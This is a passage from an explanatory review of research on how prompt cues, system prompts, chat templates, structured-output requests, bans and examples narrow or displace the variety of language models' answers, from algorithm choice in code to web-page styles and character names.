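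Sometimes the context supplies part of the answer. When Narula and colleagues added an import of functools, a Python library with a ready-made tool for storing results, memoised recursion rose from 17% to 83% of the Fibonacci programs. A model's own earlier output can have a similar effect. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a list of fitness products. If an early idea is a smart device that tracks progress, many later ideas may also combine sensors with feedback.

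A system prompt is the set of instructions that a deployed model receives before the user's first message. According to *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), it sets things like the assistant's identity, tools and output format. Everyone who uses the product therefore gets the same cues, usually without seeing them. If a coding assistant's system prompt contained the junior-developer role that made every Fibonacci program use the loop, all of its users could get the loop, even if none of them had asked for a simple approach.

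### How cues change the choice of algorithm

Narula and colleagues ran the largest test of such cues in code, with 46,535 runs covering 11 tasks, 19 kinds of cue and 15 model configurations. Eight tasks were textbook problems, and the other three (a cache, a rate limiter and a moving sum) were closer to production work. Each prompt combined a fixed task description with one cue or none. The percentages below come from runs at a temperature of 0, usually 35 per cue. Five commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, supplied 25 of the 35.

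One task was tree traversal, visiting every item in a branching data structure. A program can call itself on each branch (recursion) or keep its own list of places to return to (a stack). A third method, Morris traversal, temporarily changes links within the tree so that it needs almost no extra memory.

| Priority in the prompt | Recursion | Stack | Morris | Effective number (order 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
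| None | 54% | 46% | 0% | 1.99 |
| Readability | 89% | 11% | 0% | 1.25 |
| Correctness | 31% | 69% | 0% | 1.76 |
| Speed | 0% | 97% | 3% | 1.06 |
| Low memory use | 0% | 34% | 66% | 1.82 |

The readability and speed cues both narrowed the choice, but towards different algorithms. All three algorithms take time proportional to the size of the tree, so the speed cue didn't make any of them invalid. The memory cue changed which algorithm was most common but hardly reduced the variety.

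Ruling out recursion can't explain the effect of the memory cue. Without a cue, every program that didn't use recursion used a stack, so if the models' other tendencies had stayed the same, they would have switched to the stack. With the cue, two-thirds of the programs used Morris traversal instead. A stack's memory use grows with the depth of the tree, but if the cue ruled out the stack too, then a third of the programs violated it.

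The memory cue had an even larger effect on the rate limiter. Without a cue, 90% of the programs used a sliding window of recent request times. With the memory cue, only 3.6% did, while 71% used bucketed counters, which store a total for each time interval. But these shares include programs that failed the tests, and only 11% of the programs written with the memory cue passed, compared with 68% without a cue. The result therefore mostly shows which algorithm the models attempted, and is weak evidence of how they choose between correct programs.

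Passing the tests doesn't guarantee a good choice either. One task was to calculate the value of a written arithmetic expression. When the prompt described the project as a prototype, 70% of the programs used eval, a built-in Python function that runs text as code, compared with 6% when the prompt mentioned an interview. Using eval on text from strangers is a security risk, but the prototype programs had the highest pass rate of any project type, at 97%.

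The pooled percentages also don't show how completely a single model can switch. In a repeat of the tree experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o each used recursion in all 20 programs without a cue and Morris traversal in all 20 with the memory cue. A fixed preference for recursion would not produce this switch, although the models presumably learned the link between low memory use and Morris traversal in training.

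The same cue can also lead different models to different solutions. Given the role of a computer science professor, Claude Sonnet 4 always solved the Fibonacci task with matrix exponentiation, and its programs passed. GPT-5 attempted the same method in four of five runs, but none of its five programs passed. Gemini 3 Flash used naive recursion. A shared system prompt may therefore make each model's answers more repetitive without making different models' answers more alike.

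These effects also appeared on HumanEval. Narula and colleagues picked four of its problems that allow several algorithms and tested three models with performance and readability cues. The choice of algorithm changed in 5 of the 12 combinations of model and problem. On a problem about finding prime numbers, Claude used a sieve, which crosses out multiples, in all five runs with the performance cue, but tested numbers one by one in all five with the readability cue. Every program passed the benchmark's tests.

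### Do meaningless cues matter?

Narula and colleagues report that cues unrelated to programming, such as a team name, a colour theme or a random project code, shifted the choice of algorithm by 26 percentage points on average, compared with 67 points for cues with a relevant meaning. The 26-point figure is weaker evidence than it seems because of how the researchers calculated it.

For each model and task, the shift is the difference in results between the two cues of the same kind that differed most. Each kind of meaningless cue had nine or ten versions, including no cue, with five runs per version, so one unusual program was enough to produce a shift of 20 points. If a model ignored the cues and used one algorithm 95% of the time and another 5% of the time, the largest difference among ten versions would still average about 23 points. If it ignored the cues and chose evenly between two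 algorithms, the average would be about 66 points.

The Fibonacci results are better evidence. The constant-memory loop appeared in 35% of programs without a cue and 68–84% of those with random identifiers. The 35% is uncertain, since other runs without a cue gave 46%, but the increase is large from either starting point. The shift was also consistently towards the same algorithm, which random variation would be unlikely to produce. The identifiers might make a request look more like ordinary workplace code, where a simple loop is common, but nobody has tested this explanation.

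To separate meaning from appearance, the researchers wrote four versions of a cue about speed. Use of matrix exponentiation rose from 0% without the cue to 14% with a version in capitals, 15% with one styled like code, 17% with "performance sensitive" and 41% with a version in ordinary language. They conclude that meaning drives the effect and that surface form adds almost nothing. The increase with all four versions supports the first claim, but the second is doubtful because the gap between 14% and 41% is large. However, each commercial model supplied five of the 35 runs, so a change in only two models could account for most of that gap.

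Narula and colleagues propose three mechanisms but don't prove any of them. A cue might make the model draw on similar situations in its training text. Mentioning time or memory might bias its later choices. Or a writing style might make the algorithms that usually accompany it more likely. The results of the test of meaning and appearance fit the first two mechanisms but can't distinguish between them.

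They also examined the token probabilities in 15 of GPT-4o's Fibonacci programs, all of which used the loop. With the professor role, words related to matrix exponentiation reached a probability of 76–99.9% at some point in each program, compared with at most 8% without a role. Tokens with a probability near 100% almost certainly appeared in the output, so GPT-4o may have mentioned matrix exponentiation in a comment while still writing a loop. The role could affect what a model wrote about without changing its algorithm.

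### Naming the algorithm

Naming the algorithm was the most reliable way to control which one a model used. In 120 runs on three tasks, all the programs passed and 118 used the requested algorithm, counting different names for the same method as a match. In the other two, GPT-5 used a stack when asked for Morris traversal. GPT-5 also wrote five correct programs out of five when asked directly for matrix exponentiation, after failing every time with the professor role.

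Naming an approach was much less effective in Jangra and Muresan's contest experiments, which used more general labels and harder problems. Naming seems to work best when the name refers to a standard procedure that the model can write from memory.

A model that follows direct instructions well can still be sensitive to incidental cues. The three models in the naming test had a median shift of 40 points across the cue experiments, though that figure also compares the most different cues. If the choice of algorithm matters, it is therefore safer to ask for it by name than to rely on a role such as "expert programmer".

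### Copying from examples

Examples in a prompt can narrow answers more strongly than a role does. Liu (*In-Context Fixation*, 2026) gave six small base models eight labelled examples and then a new item to label. In one task, the models decided whether a description, such as "barks, fetches sticks", fitted a dog or a cat. They labelled dogs correctly 51–86% of the time when the examples used both labels equally, but 12% of the time or less when all eight were labelled "cat". Qwen3-8B was right 42% of the time with seven "cat" examples, but never with eight.

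The models copied even nonsense labels. When all eight examples had the same nonsense word as their label, four models repeated it with a probability above 92%. When the labels were five different nonsense words, they gave 42–67% of the probability to those words and less than 0.2% to "dog". Liu concludes that the models treat the labels in the examples as the complete list of possible answers.

However, copying may be a sensible way to continue such a text, since a ninth nonsense label is more likely than a return to real words. Instruction-tuned models might also handle the examples differently. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the usual chat format reduced the effect to 18 points. But Fortier and colleagues found a similar pattern in their open-ended metaphor experiments, where familiar examples led to less varied answers. A designer who includes three minimalist pages to show the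 required format may therefore also narrow the style.

### Chat templates

Chatbot software wraps each message in a chat template, which users rarely see. The template's markers show the model who is speaking and where each turn begins and ends. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested whether the template makes answers less varied. They gave five small instruction-tuned models nine kinds of task, with and without the template.

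The answers were more varied without the template in 41 of 45 comparisons. For Llama-3-8B, the average embedding distance between endings to the same story rose from 0.20 with the template to 0.38 without it. When asked for random news, a model using the template wrote mostly about science, but with a plain request it also wrote about sport, health and politics.

Yun and colleagues removed the template in steps to find out which part reduced variety. Replacing the special markers with meaningless ones had only a modest effect, as did deleting them and keeping the plain words "user" and "assistant". Answers varied most when only the request remained. This suggests that the conversational layout leads models towards their usual assistant-style answers, which fits Fortier and colleagues' finding that answers became less varied when they added "Sure! Happy to help." to a base model's prompt.

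Part of the gain may instead come from prompting the model in a format it wasn't trained on. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned one version of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a template and another without one. On a story-completion task, the first version scored 0.36 for variety when prompted with the template and 0.47 without it, while the second version scored only 0.40. On factual questions, however, the second version's answers were more varied than the first's in either format. The template's effect therefore seems to depend on the task and on how well the prompt matches the training.

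Removing the template can also make the answers worse. The Llama model solved 39% of a set of school maths problems with the template and 24% without it. But on the coding problems in HumanEval, it solved 16% with the template and 30% without it. Yun and colleagues suggest that extra formatting gets in the way on coding problems because they already contain enough structure, such as a function name and description.

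In *Mind the Gap*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the chat template from that of post-training. They had five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models write stories, and started each story with the opening words of a human-written one to keep the base models on task. The instruction-tuned models' stories were less varied with a chat template than with a plain text-completion prompt. But even with the plain prompt, they were less varied than the base models' stories, so removing the template only partly restored variety.

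### Asking for JSON

Software often prompts a model to answer in a data format such as JSON, which puts each value in a labelled field. In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, Parikh (2026) repeated an earlier version of the one-word census, still asking for a tree, a colour or any word, but requiring the reply in JSON.

Models agreed with each other more when they answered in JSON. For "Pick a word", the share of answers that were "serendipity" rose from 41% to 64%, and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36. Across all 31 prompts, average surprisal fell from 1.80 to 1.58 bits, which means answers became slightly easier to predict from the other models' answers. Only six models changed enough to stand out individually, and all six became more typical. Variety within each model hardly changed on average, so the convergence was mainly between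 models.

The most common answer stayed the same in 28 of the 31 categories, but individual models' unusual defaults were less stable. Parikh retested 144 of these defaults with 20 samples per format, and JSON significantly changed 53% of them. In 29% of cases, the model switched to the most common answer among all the models. JSON could also create a default. Claude Fable 5 never named cerulean as a colour in ordinary chat but always did in JSON.

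Asking for XML had a similar effect to asking for JSON, but YAML and CSV had no significant effect overall, and asking for square brackets made the answers more varied. Structure alone therefore doesn't explain the effect. Parikh suspects the cause is training on tool use, where models often write JSON or XML. Using software to force valid JSON added almost nothing to the effect of asking for it. Parikh tried only one wording per format, so the wording may account for some of the differences between formats.

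Coding agents often choose tools and libraries through structured output, so a comparison of models in ordinary chat could overestimate how much their choices differ inside an application. Parikh didn't test such choices directly, and naming a colour is much simpler than choosing a library.

### Do more specific requests produce more variety?

Adding detail to a request can narrow the answers or lead the model away from its default. *Widening the Mathematical Search Space with Abstraction‑Encouraging Prompts* compared four styles of prompt, from explicit to fully abstract, using 12,000 mathematical functions generated by three models. Models often repeated familiar functions when the prompt named a role, such as "activation function" (a component of neural networks), or a software framework, such as PyTorch. Some narrowing may be appropriate, since many mathematical functions would make poor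 activation functions. But if the aim is to find new functions, naming a familiar use can limit the search too early.

Models can settle on one interpretation of a coding request even when missing details allow several. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) compared coding tasks with versions that left out important details. The programs were 2.79 times as inconsistent on the underspecified versions. Yet on 50–73% of the underspecified tasks from one benchmark, depending on the model and version, ten programs all behaved the same way.

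Asking for clarification can make this worse. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) describes work by Richter and Papadakis in which models asked questions based on differences between their own programs. After one exchange, the models settled on a single wrong interpretation in 37–77% of tasks. If every program contains the same hidden assumption, the model won't find it by comparing them and so won't ask about it, and the user's reply may only remove disagreement about something else.

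Rewording a request without adding detail has a smaller effect. Jiang and colleagues sent paraphrases of 30 open-ended requests to 42 models. Replies to the same wording had an average cosine similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.78 for replies to different wordings. Even replies with different ideas score about 0.7, so the difference is small but not trivial.

In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) recommend asking for something specific and unusual. They collected 1.1 million poems from 16 open models, covering 15 poetic forms and 248 topics. Although the models could produce thousands of rhymes, the most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up 31–50% of all rhymes. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems.

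Their results don't directly support the advice, because they didn't compare vague and specific requests for the same kind of poem. They compared different forms by measuring the share of distinct words that two poems on the same topic had in common. Haiku were the most alike, at 0.159, and couplets the least, at 0.082, with requests for a "poem" of no particular form in between. Poems in a specific form can therefore be more or less varied than poems from an open request, although the measure also depends on the poems' length.

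The kind of detail a user adds to a prompt probably matters more than the amount. "A website for a bakery" is more specific than "a website", but may lead every model to the same warm colours and large photographs. An unusual requirement, such as a page for customers who order by telephone, could rule out the standard layout, but the resulting design could become a new default if many people used the same prompt.

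### Banning ordinary words

Even a trivial restriction on wording can remove much of an answer's content. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) told models to avoid commas, the word "the" or other common features of text. Judges rated the replies of seven instruction-tuned models as 14–48% less comprehensive. In a check on three of these models, the restricted replies kept only half of the factual claims in the unrestricted ones.

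The models could still write fuller answers under the same rules if they first wrote freely and then revised the text to comply. The revised answers kept 59–96% of the original length. Base models showed no consistent loss, so the problem seems to come from instruction tuning. The researchers suggest that this training makes a model's ability to give a full answer depend on a familiar writing style, and that the model plans a much shorter answer when it can't use that style.

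A shorter answer isn't necessarily a more common one, and this experiment didn't measure variety across repeated answers. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) measured that variety for ten prompts that asked for creative uses of objects. The prompt that banned titles and colons produced the least varied ideas, so a user who bans colons to get tidier text may also get less varied ideas.

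## What happens when the prompt forbids the default or asks for variety?

Forbidding a model's default answer removes that answer but may leave the model's other preferences unchanged. Suppose a model gives four programs 50%, 40%, 6% and 4% of the time. If the user bans the first and the others keep their relative proportions, the second rises to 80%, and the answers are more alike than before. This is called displacement: a new answer becomes dominant after the prompt forbids the old one. A ban can also make the answers much more varied. If the shares had been 80%, 8%, 7% and 5%, banning the first would have left 40%, 35% and 25%.

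### Banning the usual web page

Model Theory is an online gallery of interactive web pages that AI agents build without humans directing the content. Many of these pages have a near-black background and use Canvas 2D, a browser tool that paints pixels directly. In Model Theory's *Can You Prompt Your Way Out of Creative Convergence?*, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each built 50 pages per prompt for five prompts, for a total of 750 pages.

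| Prompt | Canvas 2D | SVG | Dark background | Light background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50.7% | 0% | 82.0% | 0.7% |
| Technical rules only | 71.3% | 0.7% | 72.0% | 0.7% |
| Ban on Canvas 2D and dark backgrounds | 1.3% | 67.3% | 0% | 64.7% |
| More about the alternatives | 60.0% | 0% | 70.7% | 0% |
| Build, criticise and rebuild | 41.3% | 2.0% | 74.0% | 10.0% |

The models obeyed the ban almost perfectly, but two-thirds of their pages then used SVG, a format that describes pictures as shapes. That is a larger share than Canvas 2D had with the standard prompt. None of the 150 standard pages used SVG, so the ban did more than redistribute pages among the remaining options in proportion to their earlier use. The rise in light backgrounds is less surprising, since a page that can't be dark has few other choices. The ban covered several features at once, so the test can't show which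 part led the models to SVG.

The ban also changed what the pages were about. The share of GPT's pages about formal logic fell from 48% with the standard prompt to 12% under the ban. Model Theory suggests that some ideas depend on the banned medium. This could explain why Claude stopped building erosion simulations, which draw individual grains. It's less convincing for GPT, which used Canvas 2D in only 12% of its pages overall.

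The fourth prompt did not help. Canvas 2D rose from 51% to 60%, a difference that could be chance. Model Theory describes this prompt inconsistently, both as telling the models about the earlier convergence and encouraging them to explore alternatives, and as giving appealing descriptions of each available technology. The second description also appears in the project's overview, *We Tried to Make AI Stop Drawing the Same Thing*. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether it helps to tell a model that its answers have converged.

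Page titles show displacement more clearly. Claude called 14 of its 50 standard pages "Tidal Memory". Under the ban, only four had that title, but others were called "Tidal Grammar", "Tidal Notation" or "Tidal Lexicon", so a count of exact titles exaggerates the change. When Claude had to criticise its first version and start again, "Tidal Memory" appeared once and "Palimpsest" 12 times. The titles still became more varied overall, with their entropy rising from 0.59 to 0.83 on a scale where 1 means every title is different.

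This is an informal project, and Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, also designed the test, helped analyse the results and wrote the overview. The two accounts of the same pages disagree about which prompt was most effective. One ranks the ban first and the other ranks self-criticism first. One account also reports that Gemini used WebGL, a tool for 3D graphics, in 48% of its pages under the ban. That would be 24 pages, but the overall share allows for only 11. Such errors make small differences unreliable, though they are unlikely to explain a rise in SVG from 0% to 67%.

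### Copying a colour from a design file

An earlier round of the same project shows how context can combine with a model's own preferences. Model Theory's *every ai draws the same thing* covers 407 pages from five model families. Nearly 80% of the pages used Canvas 2D. However, the agents could open a file describing the gallery's design, and 91% did. According to Model Theory, this file specified a near-black colour, #050510, and a "dark, minimal, museum aesthetic". Many of the agents' pages used exactly that colour.

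When the project hid the file in the 750-page test, the exact colour appeared on only 1.3% of pages, but 82% of the standard pages still had a dark background. So the file explains why so many pages used the same shade, but not why most of the standard pages were dark. Claude had its own most common shade, #0a0a0f, which it used on 21% of its pages.

Model Theory's *Sterile Replication* ran 352 agents in isolated folders with no gallery files. It reports that 99.4% of the resulting pages had dark backgrounds, and that 74.7% of the pages built with the ordinary prompt used Canvas 2D. It concludes that the defaults are in the models' weights. This is plausible, but every agent was still told to build a page for a browser sandbox, and that wording could favour certain designs. The results also led Model Theory to retract part of an earlier finding. Claude had often chosen erosion as a theme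 partly because of the design file, and without that file it usually chose drift.

### From purple gradients to cream backgrounds

Anthropic has tried to change its models' design defaults through instructions. *Prompting for frontend aesthetics* (Rajasekaran, 2025) provides text that developers can add to a prompt, with instructions for Claude to avoid overused fonts such as Inter and clichéd colours such as purple gradients on white. Anthropic put similar bans in its *Frontend Design* skill, a set of instructions that Claude loads when a user asks for an interface. An early version of the skill also included the line "No design should be the same." By December 2026, users had installed the plugin containing the skill about 1.13 million times.

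The list of designs to avoid changed over the following year:

| Date | Designs that Anthropic told Claude to avoid |
|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Inter and other overused fonts, purple gradients |
| June 2026 | Cream backgrounds with serif headlines and terracotta, near-black with one bright accent, newspaper-style layouts |
| September 2026 | The same three, plus identical rounded cards and decorative labels |

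The June list comes from a later version of Anthropic's *Frontend Design*, and the September list comes from Anthropic's *frontend-design skill*. Both allow the looks on these lists when the user asks for them.

An instruction that names alternatives can give every user the same alternatives. Cream and terracotta seem to have replaced purple gradients, and the fonts fit this pattern. Rajasekaran's guide recommended Fraunces and Playfair Display for an editorial style, and Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* lists both as part of that model's default look. The prompt for Anthropic's design tool, quoted in *Claude Design is just a 30,000-character prompt in a trench coat*, later listed Fraunces alongside Inter as overused.

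But the models changed along with the instructions, so we can't be sure that the bans caused the new look. Anthropic describes cream as Opus 4.8's own default, not as a response to a ban on purple. New training data or changes in post-training could have produced that default. A test for displacement would send the same design briefs to one model many times, with and without the old ban, and compare how often the pages are cream.

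Anthropic does report displacement within a single model, which changes between models can't explain. In its guide to Opus 4.8, it warns that generic instructions such as "don't use cream" tend to move the model to another fixed palette instead of producing variety, but it gives no figures. The same guide still includes a short ban on Inter and purple gradients for developers to use, and Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* still included Rajasekaran's longer version in November 2026.

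The guide recommends two alternatives to a generic ban. One is to specify what the page should look like. The guide's example gives five exact colours, a typeface style and a corner radius. This should work for the same reason that naming an algorithm does, but it replaces one fixed answer with another, so everyone who copies the example will get similar pages.

The other approach is to have the model propose four visual directions and let the user choose. Anthropic recommends this for Claude Sonnet 5 to get different designs across runs, because that model doesn't accept a temperature setting. The variety depends partly on users making different choices. If the model proposes a similar four each time and most people pick the first, the designs will still converge.

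### Measuring displacement in character names

Displacement is easy to count in character names because two names either match or don't. Mozo Quesada and colleagues had 20 models write 44,782 stories in four languages, using different methods to reduce repetition. They measured the probability that two randomly chosen characters from a model's stories share a name. They then split this probability into repetition of known names, which made up at least 2% of the model's characters without any intervention, and repetition of all other names.

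The table shows averages for 19 of the models. The reviewer is a second agent that checks names against a running database and requests changes. The tracker is software that rejects overused names from a list of candidates.

| Method | Known names | Other names | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 7.0% | 0.3% | 7.3% |
| Ban on the model's 20 most common names | 0.2% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Reviewer | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
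| Tracker | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The ban nearly stopped the models from repeating known names, but they repeated other names several times as often as before. Mozo Quesada and colleagues call this the balloon effect. Gemma's most common name became Hemlock, Ministral's changed from Elias to Veyra, and one Qwen model's changed from Elara to Zog.

They also write that the new names are as concentrated as the old ones, but their averages don't support this. Total repetition fell from 7.3% to 1.6% under the ban, which is like going from an even choice among 14 names to an even choice among about 60. The model's switch to new repeated names therefore cancelled only a small part of the ban's benefit.

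One model, Llama 3.3 70B, became more repetitive under the ban, with its repetition rising from 2.8% to 8.1%. The averages exclude it. Without the ban, it rarely named its characters. With the ban, it named a character Zorvath 78 times and Zephyrine 73 times. The researchers suggest that the list of forbidden names implied that characters ought to have names.

The ban also made names less realistic. The share of characters whose names appeared in official name registers fell from 52% to 20% in English and from 43% to 9% in German. A model that can't use its usual names may invent one instead of using one of the thousands that real people have.

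A general instruction to avoid clichéd names did not reduce repetition. Repetition rose slightly on average and in 13 of the 20 models, though the change was not statistically significant. Unlike the ban, the instruction did not list which names to avoid.

### Why separate sessions can't coordinate

Rajasekaran's prompt also says that Claude still converges on common choices, such as the font Space Grotesk, "across generations", meaning across separate outputs, and must avoid this. (The same guide recommends Space Grotesk in a prompt about typography.) This instruction is harder to follow because a model in a new session has no record of which fonts it used in other sessions.

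The instruction can change the odds of each font, but it can't coordinate the choices of independent sessions. At best, it makes every font equally likely. Ten sessions choosing among ten equally likely fonts will use between six and seven different fonts on average, and the chance that all ten sessions choose different fonts is about 1 in 2,800. In practice, the odds are unlikely to be even, because every session receives the same warning about the same font and may settle on the same replacement.

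Later versions of Anthropic's skill omit the line about generations. The September version advises Claude to keep notes on what it has tried, if it can store them, which would let a later session avoid an earlier design. It also tells Claude to work through a similar brief and revise any part of its plan that would come out the same for both. This may help a model recognise its default without memory of earlier sessions, but many sessions could still recognise the same default and move to the same second choice.

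Mozo Quesada and colleagues' tracker adds memory by recording how often each name appeared before the intervention and how often it has appeared in the current run. In its strictest version, it rejects any set of candidates in which a name reaches 2% by either count, unless every set fails. This soon excludes a name such as Hemlock once it becomes common. The method used 3.3 times as many tokens as asking for a story, but the share of real names in English stayed at 44%, compared with 20% under the ban.

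Software can also vary answers across sessions without a shared memory of earlier answers. It can give each session a different random input, as Hou and Tang did when they shuffled their puzzles, though some answers may still repeat.

### Asking for a list with probabilities

The tracker gets its candidates through verbalized sampling, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed to counter the sharpening they traced partly to typicality bias. The model is prompted to give several answers instead of one, each with a probability. Software then picks an answer at random according to those probabilities.

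The reasoning is that a model with a strong default can still describe the alternatives. Suppose a model nearly always gives the same font when asked for one. When asked for five, it might list them with probabilities of 40%, 25%, 15%, 12% and 8%. If every session returned this list and software picked a font at random using those probabilities, two sessions would agree only 27% of the time, about the same as if they chose evenly among 3.8 fonts. It's better to have software choose because instruction-tuned models are poor at choosing at random.

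In the procedure for character names, the model wrote a story with placeholders, then proposed five sets of names with probabilities. Software drew one set and filled in the placeholders. Without any tracking, this reduced repetition by 89% on average, and adding the strict tracker brought the reduction to 95%. The placeholders alone don't explain the gain, because Elara was still the most common name in 8 of 19 models when the models filled them in without proposing several sets.

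Asking for several answers also made Gemma-4-31b's programs more varied in Jangra and Muresan's contest experiments. But the gain is limited, because no selection method can pick a font or algorithm that isn't among the five candidates the model lists. Since each request is separate, the same candidates can also recur across thousands of users.

### Banning one programming technique at a time

A ban can also be based on what the model has just written. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this denial prompting in *Benchmarking Language Model Creativity*. GPT-4 first solves a programming problem without restrictions. It then lists the techniques in its solution, such as recursion or a for loop, and software picks one at random to forbid. GPT-4 solves the problem again under that ban, and the process repeats up to five times, with each new ban added to the earlier ones. The earlier solutions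 stay in the conversation, so the model can see what it has already tried.

The researchers applied this to 199 of the easiest problems on the contest site Codeforces. Without bans, GPT-4 mostly used common techniques such as for loops, as human programmers did. As bans were added, it used less common and more sophisticated techniques. The process could also run out of techniques to forbid, and only 97 of the 199 problems reached five bans.

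A program can use a new technique without using a new algorithm. *CreativityPrism* (2025) gives an example from this dataset in which the first three bans are on for loops, if statements and while loops. A while loop can usually replace a for loop, so a program can satisfy the first ban with almost no change to its method. Banning an algorithm by name would target the choice of algorithm more directly.

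Lu and colleagues also used the resulting problems to test other models. A program had to pass the tests and obey the bans, and it scored higher for techniques that none of 30 human solutions had used. They found that GPT-4, the best model they tested, fell short of human creativity. In one example, a response used unusual techniques but was wrong and broke the rules, so scoring novelty alone would have overrated it. They tested one sequence of bans per problem, so their results don't show whether repeated answers to the same bans would converge on a new default.

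The benefit of denial prompting seems to depend on the task. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) adapted it to ordinary text by having GPT-4o identify the ideas in each reply and forbid them in the next. This improved a combined score for originality and quality on stories and poems, but lowered it on practical problems that require unconventional uses of everyday objects. Asking for novelty had the same pattern of effects. One possible reason is that a practical problem may have only a few workable solutions, while a poem can do without its usual imagery. Across the experiments, prompts mostly increased originality by reducing quality and did little to improve the balance between them.

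### Can prompts make ideas more original?

Designers have many methods for getting past familiar ideas, and some of them can be written as prompts. In *IDEAFix*, Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested 25 prompts on five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used 81 briefs for products, services, strategies and procedures, such as an irrigation system or a way to buy train tickets online. Each brief also came in six versions with an added adjective, ranging from typical to surprising.

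Two plain prompts served as controls. Others followed established creativity methods, including brainstorming, design thinking and TRIZ, a system of inventive principles from engineering. Four were written for language models. One of their strategies was to have the model generate ideas, sort them into categories and then produce ideas outside those categories, a form of denial prompting within a single reply.

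All the method-based prompts produced more novel ideas than the controls. The best results came from fairly simple prompts that told the model to go beyond obvious answers and to include "wild, futuristic, or playful" directions. More elaborate methods did not consistently do better. Carichon and colleagues suggest that explicitly asking for unusual ideas matters more than the steps of a particular method.

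Yet the ideas from different models remained similar, and many relied on digital technology. The researchers measured novelty as an idea's distance, in an embedding, from the ideas that the control prompts produced, which helps explain how both results can be true. If every model replaced a mobile app with a drone, all the ideas would score as more novel, although they would be no more varied.

Surprising adjectives had this kind of effect, making ideas more novel but reducing the average distance between them. A brief for a surprising kind of irrigation system may move every answer away from the usual designs, but in the same direction. The study can't show how much more similar these ideas are than those human designers would produce from the same brief, because embedding distances also reflect wording and the study compared models only with each other.

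## How can one tell which cause is at work?

A prompt can narrow the answers that one person sees, the answers that a whole population sees, or both. Entropy can separate these effects, just as it split the variety of human text by context. If P is the prompt that a randomly chosen user sends and A is the answer, then

$$H(A) = H(A \mid P) + I(A;P).$$

Here H(A|P) is the average variety within a prompt, and the mutual information I(A;P) is the variety due to differences between prompts. *Conditional Vendi Score* (Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues, 2024) uses this identity to separate a model's own variety from the variety that comes from different prompts. It also extends the identity to the Vendi score, where the total score is the score within prompts multiplied by a factor for the differences between them.

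### Equally narrow answers, different populations

Suppose half of all users send prompt 1, the other half send prompt 2, and the only answers are X and Y.

| Situation | X with prompt 1 | X with prompt 2 | Total variety | Within prompts | Due to prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both prompts favour X | 90% | 90% | 0.47 bits | 0.47 | 0 |
| Prompt 1 favours X, prompt 2 favours Y | 90% | 10% | 1 bit | 0.47 | 0.53 |
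| The same, with a system prompt that overrides the difference | 90% | 90% | 0.47 bits | 0.47 | 0 |
| The same, with a system prompt that multiplies the odds of X by nine | 98.8% | 50% | 0.82 bits | 0.55 | 0.27 |

In the first two situations, a user who repeats a request gets the same answer 90% of the time. But two randomly chosen users agree 82% of the time if both prompts favour X, and only 50% of the time if the prompts favour different answers.

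If a company serves the users with different defaults through one product, and its system prompt makes everyone's answers favour X, the total variety falls from 1 bit to 0.47. No user can notice this by repeating a request, because each still gets one answer 90% of the time. If the system prompt only raises the odds of X, the average variety within a prompt increases from 0.47 to 0.55 bits, while the population's answers become more alike.

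Claude Sonnet 4's Fibonacci programs are an extreme example. In repeated runs by Narula and colleagues at a temperature of 0, the model used a loop all 20 times as a junior developer and matrix exponentiation all 20 times as a professor. If half of all users assigned it each role, the total entropy of its answers would be 1 bit, all of it due to the prompt. If everyone assigned the junior role, the total would be zero.

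A system prompt or chat template that appears in every prompt adds nothing to the mutual information I(A;P), even if it causes the answers to converge. Zero mutual information therefore doesn't prove that training caused a default. The only way to find out is to remove the shared text and see whether the answers still converge.

Small samples cause the opposite error. If a model gives each of two answers half the time regardless of the prompt, a test with ten prompts and five replies to each will still make the prompt appear to explain about 0.15 bits of the variation in answers. With 50 replies to each prompt, the figure falls to about 0.01. Shuffling the prompt labels and repeating the calculation gives the level expected by chance for a given dataset.

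### How much depends on the prompt?

Haase and colleagues compared the effects of prompts, models and chance on replies in a January 2026 study, *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*. They asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 replies for each pairing of model and prompt. Software scored the originality of each idea. The researchers then calculated each reply's average score and number of ideas, and split the variance in each measure into four parts.

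| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Particular pairings of model and prompt | 12% | 11% |
| Repeated sampling | 11% | 34% |

The pairing of model and prompt matters because a prompt that helps one model may not help another. Grok 4.1 ranked first for originality when the prompt called it the most creative person on the planet, but fell as low as 11th with other prompts.

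These shares describe scores, so they can't be read as shares of H(A). Two prompts could produce completely different ideas that are equally original, and the prompt's share would then be zero. Repeated sampling also looks less important for originality than it would if ideas were scored singly, because the average reply contained about 48 ideas and averaging their scores hides much of the variation.

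The prompt's share also depends on which prompts are used. Four of the ten prompts made only minor changes to the basic request, such as rewording it or adding typos, and their originality scores were about the same as the basic prompt's. The prompt's share would have been much smaller with only those prompts.

One of the four minor changes banned titles and colons. The models obeyed almost perfectly, but the share of ideas that appeared only once fell by 5.9 percentage points. Some common ideas, such as building a miniature greenhouse, appeared word for word more than 100 times. Haase and colleagues conclude that restricting the format also restricted the ideas. But part of the drop may come from their measure, which counts only exact matches as duplicates. Two greenhouse ideas with different titles count as different, so banning titles could make them duplicates without changing either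 idea.

All ten prompts also required JSON, so the study can't show whether that requirement narrowed the ideas.

### A sequence of checks

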